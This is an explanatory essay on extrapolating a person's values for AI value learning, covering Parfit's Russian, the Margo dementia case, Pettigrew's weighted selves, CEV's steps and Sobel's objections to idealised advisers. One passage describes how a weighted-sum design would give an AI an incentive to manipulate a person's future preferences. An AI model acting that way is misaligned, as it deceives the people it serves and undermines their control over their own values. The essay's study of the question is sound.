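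Parfit first told the story in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), where the young man spoke only of a "later self". The word "corrupted", added in 1984, implies that this later self is also worse, which doesn't follow from its being different.

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objects that the argument proves too much. If the husband is a different self who cannot release the wife, the young man was also a different self, who had no right to sign away land that the older one would inherit. Twenty years will have changed the wife too, so her promise may no longer bind her. If the husband has changed only in part, keeping his memories, traits and projects, he keeps some right to release her. Beck concludes that nobody knows how these considerations balance.

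In a reversed version of the story, a young aristocrat makes his wife promise never to let him give land to the peasants, then becomes a socialist in middle age. Many readers who approved of the first wife's refusal would want this wife to let him give the land away. If so, their verdicts depend mostly on which ideals they admire, not on whether the younger or older self holds them. An AI that copied those verdicts would need its own view of whether socialism is an improvement.

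### Margo

Carers of people with dementia face a version of the wife's problem. *Losing persons* recounts how Andrew Firlik, early in his medical training, met Margo, a 55-year-old woman with dementia who seemed to him one of the happiest people he had known. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients’ values and preferences* describes how the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin extended her case. He imagined that Margo, while fully competent, had left a document directing that if she developed Alzheimer's disease, she should receive no treatment for any other serious illness, or should even be killed. In this version, she then falls ill while still enjoying her life.

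Dworkin would follow the document. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* explains his distinction between *experiential* interests in feeling good rather than bad and *critical* interests in leading a life that is meaningful by one's own standards. Critical interests often centre on relationships or long projects. According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, Dworkin holds that patients who have lost all sense of their life as a whole keep the critical interests they formed while competent, and that these matter more to their overall well-being than their experiences do. He concludes that following Margo's earlier wishes is better for her and more respectful of her autonomy.

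The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies that carers should assess the interests the patient has now. Dignity and privacy matter to the well-being of most competent adults, but they may not benefit someone with severely damaged mental abilities. Honouring the document could then seriously harm Margo for the sake of concerns she no longer has.

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes Dworkin's premise that patients with dementia can no longer generate critical interests. If some still can, what they say now may express a value, and carers should not treat it as merely a report of comfort or discomfort. How much this helps Margo depends on whether she still holds such values, but Dresser's reply to Dworkin applies even if she doesn't.

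The comparison with the Russian may also be misleading. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, which discusses a criminal case over an advance euthanasia directive, reports an argument that dementia takes away a person's values without replacing them. If that is right, Margo has no rival view about how her life should go, whereas the middle-aged Russian has a rival view about land and can defend it. Only her enjoyment would then count against following the document, though Erik's theme park suggests that the enjoyment of the person who is actually there matters a good deal.

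The competent Margo may also have been wrong about the facts. She may have signed the document because she expected to be miserable, and might have torn it up had she known how content she would be. Or she might have considered her contentment irrelevant, because she did not want her life to end with years in which she recognised nobody. An extrapolation that added only the fact of her future contentment would show which view she would have taken, but it would have to start from her mind before the illness. The mind M in E(M, R) also has a date, and Dworkin and Dresser in effect disagree about which date to use.

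### Adding up the selves

People sometimes choose things that they know will change their values, whereas nobody chooses dementia. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a blog post in which Pettigrew summarises his book, gives becoming a parent and emigrating as examples. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such events *personally transformative experiences*. New parents who had been fairly indifferent to raising a child may come to value it above almost everything else.

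This is awkward for the standard theory of rational choice. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) states its rule as

V(A) = Σ_S p(S) · U(AS).

Here S is a way the world might be, p(S) is how likely the person thinks it is, and U(AS) is how much they would value doing A in that case. The best choice has the highest V. This works well for deciding whether to take an umbrella. But if having a child would change U, the rule doesn't specify which version of U to use.

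Pettigrew, who had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, proposes treating a person as a collective made up of past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions for the collective until the next self takes over. Each outcome *o* gets a weighted sum of the values that the selves give it:

U*(o) = w₁ · U_past(o) + w₂ · U_present(o) + w₃ · U_future(o).

The weights add up to 1, and the future self is the one who would exist if *o* came about. U* then replaces U in the ordinary rule. The following invented example leaves out the past self.

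| Option | Present self | Future self | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Equal weights favour A, but B wins once the present self's weight exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57, so a modest shift from equality is enough to change the choice. Adding a past self can also change it. If a past self scores A at 2 and B at 8, and the weights are 0.2 for the past and 0.4 each for the present and the future, B wins by 6.4 to 5.6.

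Pettigrew argues for the weights by analogy with duties to other people. Future selves should get some weight because the decision affects them. Past selves may deserve some if the present self benefits from their sacrifices. The present self may favour itself a little. He accepts that this leaves the exact weights open, so adopting a child and remaining childless can both be rational for the same person.

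This freedom is reasonable for someone running their own life, but an AI acting for them would need numerical weights, and small differences in those weights could reverse its decision. Parfit's work suggests one way to set them. He thinks the links of memory, intention and character between a person's earlier and later selves come in degrees, so the AI could give less weight to a future self with weaker links to the present one. But this would give the least weight to the future selves of people whom a decision changes most, even when they are glad of the change, as many new parents are.

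Like the scrolling example, the sum assumes that two selves use the same scale. If the future self's numbers were half as large, 4.5 for A and 2.5 for B, equal weights would favour B by 4.75 to 4.25, even if only the units had changed. Paul raises a separate difficulty, also discussed in Pettigrew's book, that people may not know how much they would value an experience they have never had. An AI might predict that value better than they could, using records of how similar people changed, but they would still have no way to judge it themselves in advance.

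A weighted sum can also leave the AI with an incentive to influence the person's future preferences. With weights of 0.8 for the present self and 0.2 for the future self, B beats A in the example. If the AI could raise the future self's score for A from 9 to 18, A would win by 6.8 to 6.6. And if every future self gets some weight, so does the self that the murder pill would create. Setting the weights requires a way to tell which changes of value deserve respect.

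### Which changes deserve respect

A change in preferences might be legitimate if it came from new facts or sound arguments, if the person endorsed it beforehand, if they endorse it afterwards, or if nobody manipulated them. The table applies these criteria to the cases above and to two others. In an example from Arbital, someone wants revenge on the Capulet family but could be talked out of it by a long conversation about what revenge does to civilisations. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less. Giang's friend Gail has the balance he admires, and if he spends more time with her, his preferences will gradually match hers.

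| Change | New facts or sound arguments | Endorsed beforehand | Endorsed afterwards | Free of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up revenge after the talk | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| The murder pill | No | No | Yes | No, if someone slipped it to them |
| Heroin addiction | No | No | While it lasts | Often |
| The Russian's fading ideals | The story doesn't say | No | Yes | Yes |
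| Giang's new taste for frivolity | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Margo's dementia | No | No | She may be unable to judge | Yes |

New facts are the least controversial of these, because they help people get what they already wanted. But a helper can mislead with true facts by choosing which ones to show. Someone who reads accurate reports of burglaries every day, and nothing else about their town, will probably want more locks than they need. New facts also don't account for every good change, since Giang learns nothing from Gail that he didn't know.

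Arguments can change more about a person than facts can, since they can change what the person aims at. Arbital therefore separates valid arguments from those that "merely change our minds", and notes that the things able to change someone's mind might include spiral patterns of pixels that in effect hack the brain. It distinguishes the two by appealing to conditions that the person would endorse. This rules out the spirals, but people who disagree about which conditions to endorse will also disagree about which arguments are valid.

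Requiring the person's endorsement beforehand gives the expected answer for the pill, for heroin and for Giang. The avenger is the difficult case, because he may refuse the conversation if he suspects it would change his mind. An AI that required his approval of each new value would keep him as he is. It could instead ask whether he approves of the *process*, such as hearing the other side's case from someone honest, without telling him where it leads. Parfit's point that anyone who foresees a better-justified view has in effect adopted it would not apply, because a person can trust a process without foreseeing its conclusion.

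A person's later endorsement of a change in their values can't be enough to justify it, since a pill that changed their values could also make them endorse the change. Their later view is still some evidence if they know how the change came about. If people learn that a company designed a feed to make them anxious, and they wish they had never opened it, their regret is a reason to distrust the change, while indifference would be a weak reason to accept it.

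Whether someone was manipulated into a new value depends on how others treated them, and it is weak evidence of whether the value is good. A parent might trick a bored child into joining a mathematics club, and the child might come to love mathematics for life. The trick may have been wrong, but few people would want an AI to ignore the love of mathematics that came from it. A person can also lose their ideals without anyone manipulating them.

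None of these marks is sufficient alone. A reasonable test would combine them, requiring that the earlier person accepted the process, or would have if honestly informed about it, and that the later person still accepts the change after learning how it happened. The pill fails the first condition, and Giang meets both. The Russian fails the first if his ideals simply wore away, but might meet it if he had spent years arguing with people he respected. That distinction seems right, although Parfit doesn't say which happened. The woman who now prefers scrolling probably fails the test if the products that changed her were designed to hold her attention and she would have objected to that a month earlier.

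### When predicted regret shows a mistake

People often treat regret as proof that a choice was wrong. A forecast of regret can be useful to an AI, but the AI can't tell from it why the person will feel regret. Suppose a man signs a five-year lease on a remote cottage, and an AI reliably forecasts that he will regret it within a year. The cottage may turn out to be damp, or it may be just as he expected, but he may have come to like cities.

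To tell a mistake from a change of taste, an AI can ask whether the man would still sign if he kept his *present* values but knew what he will know later. If he wouldn't, the regret points to a mistake, and if he would, it reflects a change of taste. The AI is then using a small extrapolation of his present values to check a forecast of his regret.

A change of taste can still matter. The man's future self has to live in the cottage, so his boredom counts for the same reason that Erik's does. His loss of interest would matter much less if he had instead given money to a cause. Pettigrew's Fernando, for example, can bind his pension scheme to give 10 per cent of his payments to effective charities once he retires, knowing that by then he will prefer to leave the money to his children. His later disappointment is real, but the charities may be just as effective as he thought.

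A later self's regret can count even when that self has no better information. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, but tells himself that he has to stop Steve from hurting others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred diminished, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky counts this predictable horror against the murder now. The horror matters because Fred already wants to become the person who would feel it. This reason doesn't apply to the middle-aged Russian's regret over the lost estates, because the young Russian does not want to become that man.

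In other cases regret gives no guidance or the wrong guidance. Pettigrew's Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise above what the novel can meet, and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love that particular child and be glad she had them, but this predictable gladness is a poor reason not to wait.

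Parenthood also shows where checking against present values fails. New parents learn what having a child is like and come to value different things, and they may be unable to say whether the knowledge or the new values explain their delight. If the same experience produces both, an AI can't add the knowledge without changing the values.

When an extrapolation is uncertain, CEV gives more weight to warnings than to positive requests. Yudkowsky measures the *distance* of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's unimaginably distant selves would place huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping them from destroying existing cheesecakes. He sets a stricter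 limit for a person helping a friend. The helper should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and should accept the friend's decision if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees.

Giving more weight to a future self's warnings makes sense when waiting keeps both options open. If an AI predicts that someone will be horrified by a tattoo, it can suggest waiting before getting it. In the Russian's case, an AI that advises the young man to wait sides with his later self, because if he doesn't sign the estates away now, the decision passes to a middle-aged landowner who will keep them.

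## How an extrapolation is computed, step by step

Asking an AI to act on "what I would want if I knew better" gives it a goal but doesn't specify how to compute it. Yudkowsky uses the word "dynamic" for whatever process takes in a person's mind and returns their volition. He warns that calling a process a dynamic doesn't show that it works, because one could also apply the label to a process that models Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of his leaves.

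In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), which relates CEV to moral philosophy, Yudkowsky compares the task to writing a chess program. A programmer can't implement an instruction to make good moves if "good" only means wise and well-informed. A more useful definition of a good move is one that, combined with the opponent's replies, leads to a position that passes a fixed test for a win. A program with unlimited computing power could then play perfectly by searching, and a real program can approximate that search.

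For a person's volition, the corresponding calculation has four steps:

1. Build a model that predicts the person's decisions.
2. Within that model, separate what the person values from what they believe.
3. Apply the reflection procedure R, which corrects beliefs and may add time, arguments or personal growth.
4. Read off what the resulting idealised self would advise the actual person to do.

### The glass of bleach

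Muehlhauser and Williamson describe someone who wants to drink from the glass on the table because they think it holds water, when it really holds bleach. Some invented numbers show how the calculation runs. Suppose that drinking water is worth 10 to a thirsty woman, drinking bleach is worth −1,000, and leaving the glass alone is worth 0. She is 99.9 per cent sure that the glass holds water. The expected value of drinking is then

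0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 9.99 − 1 = 8.99.

Since 8.99 is more than 0, an accurate model of her decisions correctly predicts that she will drink. If an AI only helped her do what it predicted she would do, it would pass her the glass.

The AI knows that the glass holds bleach. To extrapolate, it keeps her three values, replaces her probability that the glass holds water with its own, and recalculates the decision. Drinking is now worth −1,000, so she would leave the glass alone.

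| Whose belief the calculation uses | Probability of water | Value of drinking | Value of not drinking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman's | 99.9% | 8.99 | 0 | Drink |
| An AI that knows it is bleach | 0% | −1,000 | 0 | Don't drink |
| An AI that thinks it is probably water | 95% | −40.5 | 0 | Don't drink |

As the last row shows, the AI doesn't have to be certain what is in the glass. With these values, drinking is worthwhile only if the probability of water is above 1,000/1,010, or about 99.01 per cent, so an AI that agrees with her that the glass probably holds water may still have good reason to stop her.

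The AI's mistakes also carry over into the answer. If the AI wrongly believed that a glass of water was bleach, the same arithmetic would lead it to keep a thirsty person from drinking it. Yudkowsky's comment therefore assumes that the AI understands the world much better than the person does.

The substitution works only because the model stores her values and beliefs separately. A cruder model might contain a single rule, that she drinks from any clear glass in front of her when she is thirsty. It would predict her behaviour equally well, but it would have no separate belief to correct with the fact about the bleach. Even if a model does separate values from beliefs, an AI that sees only her choices may be unable to tell which values and beliefs produced them.

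Some of what guides people may be neither a belief nor a value. Goetz's *Ethics is not geometry* repeats an allegedly true story about a psychology professor who taught conditioning and paced up and down as he lectured. His students agreed to look interested whenever he moved to the left and bored whenever he moved to the right. By the end of the semester he was giving the entire lecture from the front left corner, and he was surprised when they asked him why. He had adapted to his students without forming any belief about what they were doing. An AI that searched his beliefs for a mistake would find none that explained where he stood. It would also have to decide whether he valued attentive students or the left side of the room, since standing on the left would no longer get him attention from next year's students.

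Goetz concludes that a value consists of a person's knowledge, ways of thinking and surroundings together, so changing any of them produces a different value. That seems too strong for the glass of bleach, since learning what is in the glass doesn't change the thirsty woman's aim. The claim is more plausible for habits like the professor's, where nobody can identify an aim that stays the same when the circumstances change.

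Predicting decisions accurately may not be enough for the first step either. The essay *coherent extrapolated dreaming* asks what kind of model captures whatever it is in a person that we hope to amplify, and argues that CEV has no theory of what can become wiser. A program trained on someone's social media posts, for example, might predict the next post very well. But giving it new facts might not show how the person would respond to them, because it could match the posts without reproducing how the person changes their mind. An extrapolation needs a model that stays accurate under the changes R makes, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

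### The improvements that CEV makes

In the glass of bleach example, the reflection procedure has to correct only one belief. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) makes four improvements to everyone, and Yudkowsky gives an example or a reason for each.

*Knowing more* covers cases like Fred's boxes, where the person lacks a fact. *Thinking faster* covers cases where they have the facts but haven't worked out what follows. For example, someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought they would see and prefer a simple method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase for thinking better, for instance with more neurons.

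*Being more the people we wish we were* changes desires as well as beliefs. Fred wants to murder Steve, but he also hopes to hate nobody, and this step adds that hope to the extrapolation. He describes the hope in mythical terms as growing into a celestial being of pure energy. The AI predicts that it would grow stronger over the years, even after Fred learned that no such beings exist. Correcting his belief therefore leaves the hope in place, and the hope removes his wish to kill.

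*Having grown up further together* requires the AI to model people influencing one another. Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell, because real people live among others and he thinks some of what makes them kinder comes from social life. He doesn't assume that every social influence should be included, though, and suggests that people might not want the calculation to search for the most appealing trash-talk television.

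CEV also gives people some say over R. Before determining what kind of AI Fred would want, the calculation determines which of his desires he wants it to take into account. If Fred is ashamed of his envy, he could have it left out. But the programmers still have to write the initial procedure for asking him, and that procedure can affect his answer.

Arbital's shorter list consists of facts, arguments and self-understanding. It also allows some added self-control, though Arbital acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others. Its example of self-understanding is someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, but would change their mind after seeing a printout of their emotions that revealed a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them. In Arbital's entry on CEV as a target for AI, people would know everything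 the AI knows, think as fast as it does and understand themselves perfectly.

None of these lists comes close to a computer program. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, which proposes an alternative to CEV, describes the extrapolation process as rather loosely defined but adds that no replacement has been widely accepted.

Yudkowsky came closest to a concrete procedure when he described to a reader a year of thought and fifty years of growing up. The original proposal for extrapolation therefore includes a simulated later self, but this self lives under chosen conditions and may never see the trash-talk television that the real person would have spent some of those fifty years watching.

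So anyone who objects in principle to consulting a simulated future self is also objecting to CEV. But Yudkowsky did not insist on a full simulation, and a rougher model would be less likely to create conscious simulated people.

### Spread, muddle and distance

A person could turn out in many different ways after fifty years of growing up. Yudkowsky used three quantities to describe how far an AI should trust the result of an extrapolation. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

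*Spread* is the unpredictability of the answer. If someone can't decide between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, an AI might run its model of them 1,000 times and get Detroit in 520 runs and Salt Lake City in 480, which is little better than a coin toss. Yudkowsky supposes that this person would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. If they wish to be nicer, including that wish in R makes most of the runs agree. Including such a wish can also increase spread when someone is undecided about what kind of person to become, because hundreds of later choices may depend on the outcome, and all of them become harder to predict.

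*Muddle* is self-contradiction. Suppose Fred refuses even to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be bewildered and indignant to find box A empty. Running the model more times would not resolve the contradiction, because it is in Fred rather than in the AI's predictions.

*Distance* depends on how firm the steps leading to the result are, as well as on how hard the result would be to explain.

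| Distance | How the present person relates to the result |
|---|---|
| Zero | It is their actual decision |
| Short | They would readily agree once someone explained it |
| Medium | They would need a long education and much argument, after which it would seem obvious |
| Long | They would find it incomprehensible, and not merely outrageous or annoying |

Fred's wish not to kill Steve is at medium distance, because he would have to lose much of his hatred to recognize it. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would call this distance short, as in the case with the boxes. A result can therefore be distant partly because people have no experience of the kind of change that leads to it.

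The three quantities all weaken the case for acting on a result, but they weaken a "yes" faster than a "no", as in the cheesecake example. Yudkowsky's reason is that a "yes" controls more of the future. If there are 1,000 ways things could go, saying "no" to one leaves 999 open, while saying "yes" to one rules out the other 999. If the distant self is wrong, its "no" removes at most one option, but its "yes" can remove every option that was better.

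The asymmetry is easier to see if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and someone wants to know how he would write the code for a safe AI. He would need years of education first, and different educations would probably lead him to write different programs. But his current wishes already rule some programs out. It takes very little extrapolation to conclude that he would not want anyone to build a machine that fills the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

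Counting futures also catches a "yes" disguised as a "no". "Do nothing except build more cheesecake factories" is worded as a prohibition, but it leaves only one future open, so it needs as much support as a "yes". The count is a poor guide when the options differ greatly in value. If only one of the 1,000 futures contains a cure for a terrible disease, ruling it out would do great harm even though the other 999 stay open.

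Yudkowsky reconsidered these rules before he finished the essay. Requiring very wide agreement before anything happens could stop people from replacing the programmers' first procedure with a better one. He therefore moved the rules from the starting procedure to a list of features that people might later want in their world, and allowed them back only if they didn't interfere with such a replacement. This means CEV could do without the safeguard of preferring a distant "no".

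He is firmer about what a newly built AI should do when spread and muddle are too great. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. Extrapolation differs in practice from forecasting because there may be nothing definite that a person would want on reflection. A living person will always want something at date *t*, so a perfect forecast always has content.

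### Two ways to improve a mind, and why neither may be enough

Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish two kinds of improved person. An *idealised* agent has certain ideal characteristics, such as unlimited speed of thought or knowledge of everything their beliefs logically imply. An *extrapolated* agent is what the original person would be like after certain changes or experiences. Extrapolated agents need not be ideal, but they must come from the original person by a particular kind of process, whereas one can specify an idealised agent without saying how anyone could become like that. CEV and some similar philosophical theories use extrapolation in this narrow sense.

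The distinction between idealising and extrapolating makes no difference in the glass of bleach example, but it matters for a nervous traveller who overestimates the danger of flying. An idealised version of her has the correct estimate because we say so. An extrapolated version has to learn it, perhaps by reading a hundred accurate accident reports. Those reports may correct her estimate but leave her more frightened than before, and so unwilling to board a plane that the idealised version would board.

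Extrapolation in the narrow sense can therefore bring in side effects of the learning process. Idealisation avoids these, but makes it harder to predict what the improved person would be like. We have no experience of people with unlimited speed of thought, so it is hard to say whether a nervous traveller who had it would still be nervous, or still care about the trip.

In his comment, Yudkowsky doubts that either method is sufficient. A model that predicts a person accurately would be very messy, because people are. To act on what someone wants, an AI needs their preferences in a consistent form, and he thinks neither editing such a model at one point and running it forward nor supposing that the person has infinite knowledge will produce this. He prefers to say that the AI "construes" a volition, meaning it performs whatever well-specified operations on the model turn out to be necessary.

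A man will pay £5 for a mug in a shop, but once he owns it, he won't sell it for less than £10. Many people behave like this, weighing a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. The man already knows everything relevant about the mug, so he has no false belief to correct. Simulating his future gives a different price depending on whether the simulation starts with the mug in the shop or on his shelf. An AI that has to decide whether he should have the mug or £7 needs a single price, and neither correcting his beliefs nor simulating his future supplies one.

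One solution is to show him both prices and ask which he stands by. Another is to add a rule that counts only what he ends up with, not what he had before. Each is a further part of R that someone has to choose.

### Advice instead of imitation

Once the AI has an idealised self, it still has to work out from that self's wishes what the actual person should do. The simplest method is imitation, in which the AI finds out what the idealised self would do in the person's place and helps the person do the same.

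Muehlhauser and Williamson use the example of someone who wants to see a film to show why imitating a person's fully informed self fails. Looking up when the film starts would be good for this person, but their fully informed self already knows every starting time and so doesn't want to look them up. An AI that relied on imitation would conclude that checking the times has no value for a person who doesn't know them.

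Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. It means defining what is true of something by what would be true under a certain condition, while overlooking that the condition would change the thing being asked about. Here the condition is full information, which removes the need for information. The same mistake makes lessons, practice and second opinions look worthless, because the idealised self doesn't need them.

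What an idealised self rightly wants for itself can also be dangerous for the actual person. Suppose a man who used to drink heavily is invited to a wine tasting. His idealised self has perfect self-control, so it would go, enjoy two small glasses and leave. The actual man would keep drinking until the bar closed.

The solution is to ask the idealised self for advice. In a 1986 definition quoted by Muehlhauser and Williamson, the philosopher Peter Railton says that a person's good is what he would want *himself to want* if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. The idealised self judges what the actual person should pursue, given everything that person doesn't know and can't do.

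| Situation | What the idealised self would do in the person's place | What it would advise the actual person to do |
|---|---|---|
| The glass holds bleach | Leave it | Leave it |
| The person doesn't know when the film starts | Go straight to the cinema | Look up the time |
| A former heavy drinker gets an invitation to a tasting | Go, and stop after two glasses | Stay at home |
| A beginner stands at the top of a steep ski slope | Ski down | Take the lift down |

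The two methods agree in the bleach example, so step four is easy to miss there. They disagree whenever the improvement removes a weakness that the actual person has to live with. A 1982 definition by the economist John Harsanyi, also quoted by Muehlhauser and Williamson, doesn't make this distinction. It equates what someone rationally wants with what they would prefer if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for choosing. Taken literally, this gives the wrong answer about the film times.

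To give advice, the AI needs two models of the same person. It uses a model of their idealised self to judge outcomes and a model of their actual self to predict what they will do. In the wine example, only the model of the actual self predicts the drinking that follows the two small glasses. So the last step of an extrapolation usually includes a forecast of how the person would behave, but the idealised self decides whether that behaviour would be good for them.

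Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, describes how a personal AI adviser might be built along similar lines. It would use interviews, questionnaires and possibly the user's online behaviour to model both the user's present self and their "aspirational self", the person they wish to be. If the user asked whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous host, the adviser would compare the two models and give the answer most likely to narrow the gap between them.

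This aim is close to Railton's, but it can reintroduce imitation. If the former drinker aspires to drink in moderation, going to the tasting and trying to have only two glasses seems to narrow the gap. Whether it would narrow or widen the gap depends on the forecast of what he will do there. An aspirational self also differs from an idealised one because it comes from the user's own picture of who they want to be, which Lang acknowledges may be incomplete, romanticised or contradictory.

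The user's values may also change. Lang calls the resulting choice the Anchoring Problem. The adviser can "drop anchor" and preserve the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever the user now aspires to. In the notation E(M, R), the adviser either keeps the original M or replaces it with a newer one. Lang would have the adviser discuss each apparent change with the user and reason with them about whether the user has reconsidered an aspiration or is only struggling to live up to it. This is slower than calculating without consulting the user, but it lets the user correct the AI's model.

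Railton's idealised self advises the person, whereas in CEV the advice goes to the AI. Yudkowsky thought that an AI running CEV should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because he wanted humanity to work out its own philosophy. He also objected to a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous and then grants it when Fred angrily orders it to, and thought that giving Fred such a genie would be hardly different from murder. For everyday help between people, however, he would let Fred's considered disagreement settle the matter. An assistant on someone's phone is powerful in some ways and ordinary in others, so it is not obvious which rule should apply to it.

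The philosophical theories and CEV also have different purposes. As Muehlhauser and Williamson explain, philosophers such as Railton are trying to say what it *is* for something to be good for a person, so one clear counterexample is a serious problem for their theories. CEV for an individual is a method an AI can use to find out what is good for that person, and a method can be useful without being right every time. CEV is therefore less vulnerable to some objections, but both face the philosopher David Sobel's doubts about whether an idealised self could give reliable advice at all.

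### Whether running values forward yields anything new

In the discussion below his essay, Goetz objected that an extrapolation can't teach anyone anything, because the AI starts with the person's present values and runs them forward, so whatever comes out must have been there already. He was replying to another commenter, Michael Vassar, who had suggested extrapolating people's possible preferences over the different environments they might create for themselves, and acting on a weighted balance of the results. Goetz compared this to trying to improve an estimate of an asteroid's position by simulating its movement into the future and then tracking it back to the present, which can't add precision that the first estimate lacked.

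But many extrapolations do add outside information. The woman with the glass didn't know about the bleach, and she couldn't have learned about it by thinking about her own values. The AI supplied that fact, and her values determined what she would want if she knew it.

The case is harder when the AI adds no facts and only gives the person more time to think. Even then, the asteroid comparison leaves out the purpose of the calculation. Astronomers who know an asteroid's position and velocity have the information that determines whether it will hit the Earth, but they don't know the answer until they calculate it. Similarly, the rules of chess and the position on the board determine the best move, but players can still spend an hour looking for it.

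Arbital gives the example of asking a superintelligence how many grains of sand your brain would think were on a beach if it could hold everything the superintelligence knows and think very quickly. The answer would tell you how many grains there are, even though the question was about your brain. Arbital argues that moral questions can work the same way, so if a trustworthy and sufficiently intelligent AI told you that after some thought you wouldn't want to eat cows, you would learn something about whether eating cows is right.

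A beach has a definite number of grains whatever anyone thinks. The analogy assumes, as Arbital's theory does, that a person's moral thinking likewise approximates a definite function, and that the function's output is what the person means by "right". Someone who rejects the theory will say that the simulation shows only what the person would come to think. That may be all the AI needs for value learning, provided its aim is to act on what the person would want rather than to settle what is right.

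People can't easily work out for themselves what they would conclude after more thought. Yudkowsky writes that he doesn't know which arguments would move him, and that he might have qualities he would acknowledge only if someone pointed them out. A woman may believe that needless suffering is wrong and know how the farm that supplies her eggs treats its hens, without connecting the two. Simulating a year of her thinking could reveal the conclusion she would draw, which would be new to her even though she already had both premises.

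The simulated person needs some way of making progress on the question. Yudkowsky says he chips away at a problem and waits for a good idea, and he wants CEV to extrapolate this process. He warns that if people stopped doing it and asked their extrapolated volitions instead, the answer might one day be that asking is the only method they know.

Goetz's objection is strongest where a person's present mind doesn't determine an answer. His essay uses the example of the fear of snakes, which presumably evolved because some snakes are poisonous. He imagines a world full of friendly robotic snakes and asks whether people who dislike them have a value that an AI should preserve or a bias that it should correct. In the past, disliking snakes and avoiding poison mostly called for the same behaviour, so someone's past behaviour may not show which of the two they cared about. Goetz argues that adding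 evidence about their other values won't help, because that evidence doesn't contain the missing information either.

An extrapolation will still return an answer when a person's present values leave the question open. A simulated woman who first sees a robotic snake in a sunny garden, where a child is playing with it, may decide that she only ever minded the poison. If she first sees one in the dark, she may decide that she hates all snakes and always did. Her answer depends on which encounter the designer of the reflection procedure put first.

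## How far the answer depends on the way of reflecting

The simulated woman's opinion of robotic snakes depended on where she first met one, even though neither calculation contained an error. E(M, R) can give a definite answer for each reflection procedure R, but the answer can vary with the procedure. An instruction to act on what she would want on reflection is therefore incomplete until someone chooses a procedure.

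How much the choice of reflection procedure matters depends on how often reasonable procedures give different answers. Philosophers were arguing about this before Yudkowsky proposed CEV, because many hold that what is good for a person is whatever that person would want if fully informed.

### An adviser who has lived every life

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, illustrates the appeal of this theory with someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. Eating some would benefit them, so their present desires are a poor guide to their good. The usual remedy is to ask what they would want if they had all the relevant facts and knew what it would be like to live through each option. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had already called that approach unworkable. His four objections are also relevant to an AI that models an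 idealised self.

People's outlooks change, so a woman fully informed at 20 may disagree with the same woman fully informed at 50 about what is best for her. Choosing one age over the other seems arbitrary, and combining their wishes requires deciding how much weight to give each.

One reply, drawing on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is to have the advisers form a parliament. An AI simulates many versions of the person, starting from different dates and developing along different paths. Some of these versions then vote and trade with one another over what the actual person should do. Yudkowsky considers this the best model so far. He had wanted to evaluate a spread of possible selves since 2004, and he thinks only the available hardware limits how many versions can take part.

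A parliament always gives an answer, but the answer can depend on its rules. Suppose 100 possible selves of one man consider where he should live.

| Number of selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | City | Coast | Village |
| 35 | Village | Coast | City |
| 25 | Coast | Village | City |

Three ordinary voting rules give three different results. If the option with the most first choices wins, he moves to the city. If the last-placed option drops out and the other two go to a run-off, the coast's 25 supporters switch to the village, which beats the city by 60 to 40. If the selves compare the options two at a time, the coast wins, beating the city by 60 to 40 and the village by 65 to 35. Letting the selves trade votes might help if some of them care more than others, but measuring who cares more requires a common scale, which was also a difficulty for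 Pettigrew's weighted sum. Someone also has to decide which selves sit in the parliament. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, choosing at random would give mad selves a majority.

Two more objections concern what the adviser would have to go through. Some lives seem impossible to judge without living them, and living one can prevent the adviser from properly experiencing another. In Sobel's example, an adviser who has experienced several of the first kisses you could have had can't experience the next one as someone who has never kissed anybody. The adviser might avoid this problem by forgetting each life before living the next, then recovering all the memories at the end.

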